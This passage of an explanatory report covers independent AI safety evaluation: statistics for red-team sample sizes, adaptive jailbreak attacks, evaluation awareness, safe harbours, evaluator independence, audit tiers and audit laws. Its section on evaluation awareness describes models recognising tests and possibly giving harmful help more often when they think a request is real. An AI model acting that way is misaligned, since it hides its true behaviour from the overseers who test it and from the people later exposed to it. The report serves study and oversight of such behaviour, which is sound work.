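As with Gray Swan's private tests, outsiders can't check the verdicts. Dingeto and Leeney had a second model recheck 178 of them, and its verdicts on whether the attack had done harm matched the originals 92.1% of the time. Both work for the software company StackOne. Their benchmark also compares other developers' filters with one they trained on the benchmark's attack records. They kept some tools and attack types out of the training to check that the filter also worked on attacks unlike those it was trained on. That is a sensible precaution, but maintainers who rank their own product have even more reason to allow an independent inspection.

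### How many prompts a test needs

To compare two systems that each receive a separate random sample of prompts, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each system. Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of harmful answers, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To distinguish 53% from 43%, the tester needs about 390 prompts per system. CCDH's observed gap was slightly smaller, at 9.2 points, which is why it would have needed about 460.

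Differences between the best models take far more attacks to detect. On Gray Swan's chemical test, the break rates for GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were 2.3% and 1.4%. If those were the true rates, an evaluator would need about 3,500 attacks on each model to have an 80% chance of telling them apart.

Sending the same prompts to both systems can reduce the number of prompts needed. If verdicts differed between the two systems on 20% of the prompts, about 155 prompts would be enough to detect a ten-point gap. Sending them once would take about three hours at the rate Wang and colleagues used for chat apps.

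The formula for FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches, (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies when a tester sees no failures in n trials, with p as the true failure rate. About 300 trials without a failure put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If there is one failure, the tester needs about 470 trials for the same bound. To put the rate below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

These trials have to be independent, and repeated answers to the same prompt usually aren't. If each prompt gets m answers, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth only about

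n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 30 prompts, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers are worth about 55. If none were harmful, the tester could put the failure rate below only about 5%.

### What a random sample can't rule out

These calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a system's safeguards. A test of 300 random phrasings would miss it 97% of the time, and the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 1%. An attacker who found that phrasing could reuse it for many requests, and the safeguards might fail close to 100% of the time.

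Skilled people can find such weaknesses much faster than random search because they learn from each refusal. Software can do some of this too. In a small experiment with 96 paired cases, Dingeto and Leeney found that allowing repeated attempts raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points. Letting the attacking model adapt added another 8.3 points, though the margin of error for that gain included zero.

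A report on an adaptive test should give the testers' experience, hours and access, not just the number of prompts. Even then, failure to break a system is weak evidence that nobody can. If ten independent teams all fail, the chance that a similar team would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 failed teams, more than any evaluator is likely to pay for. A criminal group with more skill or time than these teams might still succeed.

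Testers need both random samples, which can track ordinary performance from month to month, and adaptive attackers, who are much better at finding serious weaknesses.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a large set of secret prompts can give misleading results if a model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

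*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition.

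The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones, so the leading models of late 2026, which the study didn't include, probably score even higher. Red-teaming prompts can be especially easy to spot. On StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests for testing jailbreaks, Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the transcripts as tests at least 90% of the time on every question it received.

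These scores probably overstate what a model notices without prompting, because the researchers asked directly. All the models also tended to judge conversations written by Claude as more genuine, and Li and colleagues found that the source of the real conversations could change the ranking.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1% between the two contexts. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' explicit remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behaviour.

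Other evidence is less reassuring. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering internal signals linked to awareness also changed the models' safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, which made the results too unreliable.

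If a model does behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, the effect on its score could be large. Suppose it gives harmful help with 2% of the requests it thinks are tests and 10% of those it thinks are real. If it recognises 90% of benchmark prompts as tests, its failure rate on the benchmark will be 2.8%. If it also mistakes 20% of real harmful requests for tests, its failure rate on real requests will be 8.4%, three times as high.

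A model's suspicion that it is being tested is probably a less serious problem for tests of crude misuse than for tests of how a model acts when it has freedom to pursue a task. A person who bluntly asks for a weapon recipe sends much the same text as a benchmark, so a model that refuses because it suspects a test would refuse that person too. But a distressed teenager's messages look much less like a test, and a model might treat them differently from CCDH's prompts.

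Li and colleagues recommend publishing test-awareness scores alongside safety results. A tester could also ask the model, in separate sessions, which prompts looked like tests, then compare its failure rate on those prompts with its failure rate on the rest. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, meaning the ability to examine a model's internal activity. This could reveal test awareness that the model's answers don't show, but few outsiders get such access.

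### Terms of service and safe harbours

A tester with a good method may still lack permission to use it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere's terms mentioned benchmarking, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader restrictions on competing products. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 had neither kind of restriction.

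A university's safety test isn't a competing product in any ordinary sense, so the five broader clauses may not forbid it. But a company can close an account without asking a court to interpret the contract. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because the two companies are rivals, this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic team.

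Red-teamers also risk losing access because their prompts usually break the company's rules on harmful use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* notes that researchers need accounts to study these systems and that the companies can restrict those accounts.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour that would protect researchers from penalties for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period.

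If protection required notice before a test, covert tests like GAO's would end, so researchers should be able to give notice afterwards. A ban on commercial aims could exclude Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis, which publish some of the most detailed rankings. Brundage and colleagues would instead make protection depend on following best practices, which seems better suited to a field with so many commercial evaluators.

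Companies could object that criminals would claim to be researchers after getting caught. To prevent that, researchers could register a sealed plan with a university or regulator before testing, and the company could see it once testing ends. Anyone without a registered plan would get no protection.

### Who pays the evaluator and who lets them in

Evaluators' independence became a public issue in September 2026. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the field's science and independence. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider advanced AI a grave danger. An evaluator might be too lenient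 because of company money or too alarmed because of strong prior beliefs, so readers should know about both.

Paying the same fee whatever the result doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the evaluator may still hope for more work. In other industries, concern often starts when one client supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI evaluators may find it hard to stay below that level because so few companies build leading models.

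A shared fund could help, with companies paying in proportion to their size and an independent body choosing the evaluator. A company being tested would then have no contract to withdraw, though it might still control access to the model.

Even when outside evaluators get access to a model, that access is often poor. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes researchers sharing a single API connection with other testers and hitting its usage limits before they can finish a thorough test. It also reports that accurate tests of models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive to build.

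OpenAI's newest programme shows how much depends on the terms of access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced that staff from four organisations would become embedded assessors, with access to some internal models, training processes and employees.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group. She said that only two of the assessing organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

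This improves on short tests before release. But much of the work concerns undesirable behaviour by the models themselves, so it may reveal little about the filters that customers encounter.

### Auditors who check what they can't publish

Brundage and colleagues think auditors could examine companies' private evidence on the public's behalf. An auditor would see a company's internal tests, logs and safety documents, then publish a redacted report or a summary. Financial auditors already work in a similar way.

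The proposal has four levels of assurance, with very rough cost estimates:

| Level | Length | Cost | Basis for the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | API tests, with heavy reliance on the company's statements |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Mostly evidence that the auditor collects |
| 3, high | Several years | Possibly several million dollars a year | Full access and extensive monitoring |
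| 4, very high | Continuous | Possibly several million dollars a year | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception |

At the first level, auditors can switch safety filters on and off. At the second, they also rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed. The second level is the lowest at which an audit could connect private results to the product in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible.

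Cost is a weak objection to auditing those companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the new state laws. The same cost would burden a small developer much more, which is one reason to reserve the deeper audits for the largest companies.

Security is a more serious concern, since a leak could expose a model's weights or a list of unpatched jailbreaks. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as held-out prompts. Protected hardware could run the test without showing either side the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in production, according to Brundage and colleagues. For now, auditors can work on company premises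 under confidentiality agreements, which protects the company's secrets better than the auditor's.

Audit reports might also give readers little idea of how weak a company's safeguards had been, because the company could fix problems before the auditor published, though this would be good for customers. Some of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. This doesn't make the idea wrong, but governments should get advice from people who wouldn't earn money from an audit requirement.

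### Which laws reach deployed safeguards

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Illinois is the first US state to require them. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires annual audits from 2028. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

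| Rule | Main requirement | Independent audit | Reach to deployed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | Indirect, through the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None | Only through the company's reports |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | None | Only through the company's reports |
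| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment, monitoring and "appropriate" access for outside evaluators | No defined standard of access | Possible, but depends on the access |
| US voluntary framework | Government access up to 30 days before release | None | Before release, if the company agrees |

None of these rules clearly requires an outsider to attack the live product and publish the result. The Illinois law comes closest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company's framework must describe how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it reduces that risk. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and explains each failure. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

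An auditor could check a company's deployed filters if its framework makes a specific promise about them. If the company promises that a filter will screen every biology request, for example, the auditor can look for traffic that bypasses it. A promise only to use suitable safeguards would give the auditor much less to check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes such audits as checks of companies against their own standards, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

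The auditor should have plenty of evidence. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says the Illinois law requires developers to hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The law also partly protects the auditor's independence. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says the auditor can have no financial interest in the company apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still hires the auditor, who can still hope for another contract. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, about the cost of a second-level audit, and $3 million for each later one.

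The law also covers only a narrow set of harms. Levi and colleagues explain that a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. CCDH's self-harm cases clearly fall outside this definition. GAO's bombing plan probably does too, because the list doesn't include help with ordinary explosives.

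California and New York have similar limits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires independent audits. Incident reports under their laws could still reveal a failure in use, but only after the company notices it.

The EU Code of Practice, which companies can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers more kinds of misuse than the California and New York laws. Brundage and colleagues judge that it also partly covers social harms, such as encouraging self-harm, which those laws leave out. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A company could call a brief API test appropriate, while an evaluator might reasonably ask for the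 filters, the logs and several months of access.

The US framework comes from a June 2026 executive order. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes it as formally voluntary but close to licensing in practice. Tests before release can't show whether the safeguards work a month after launch. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public may not learn what the tests found.

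Illinois requires its auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. Whoever writes those criteria before 2028 will largely decide whether an Illinois audit includes attacks on the product customers use or only a review of the company's documents.
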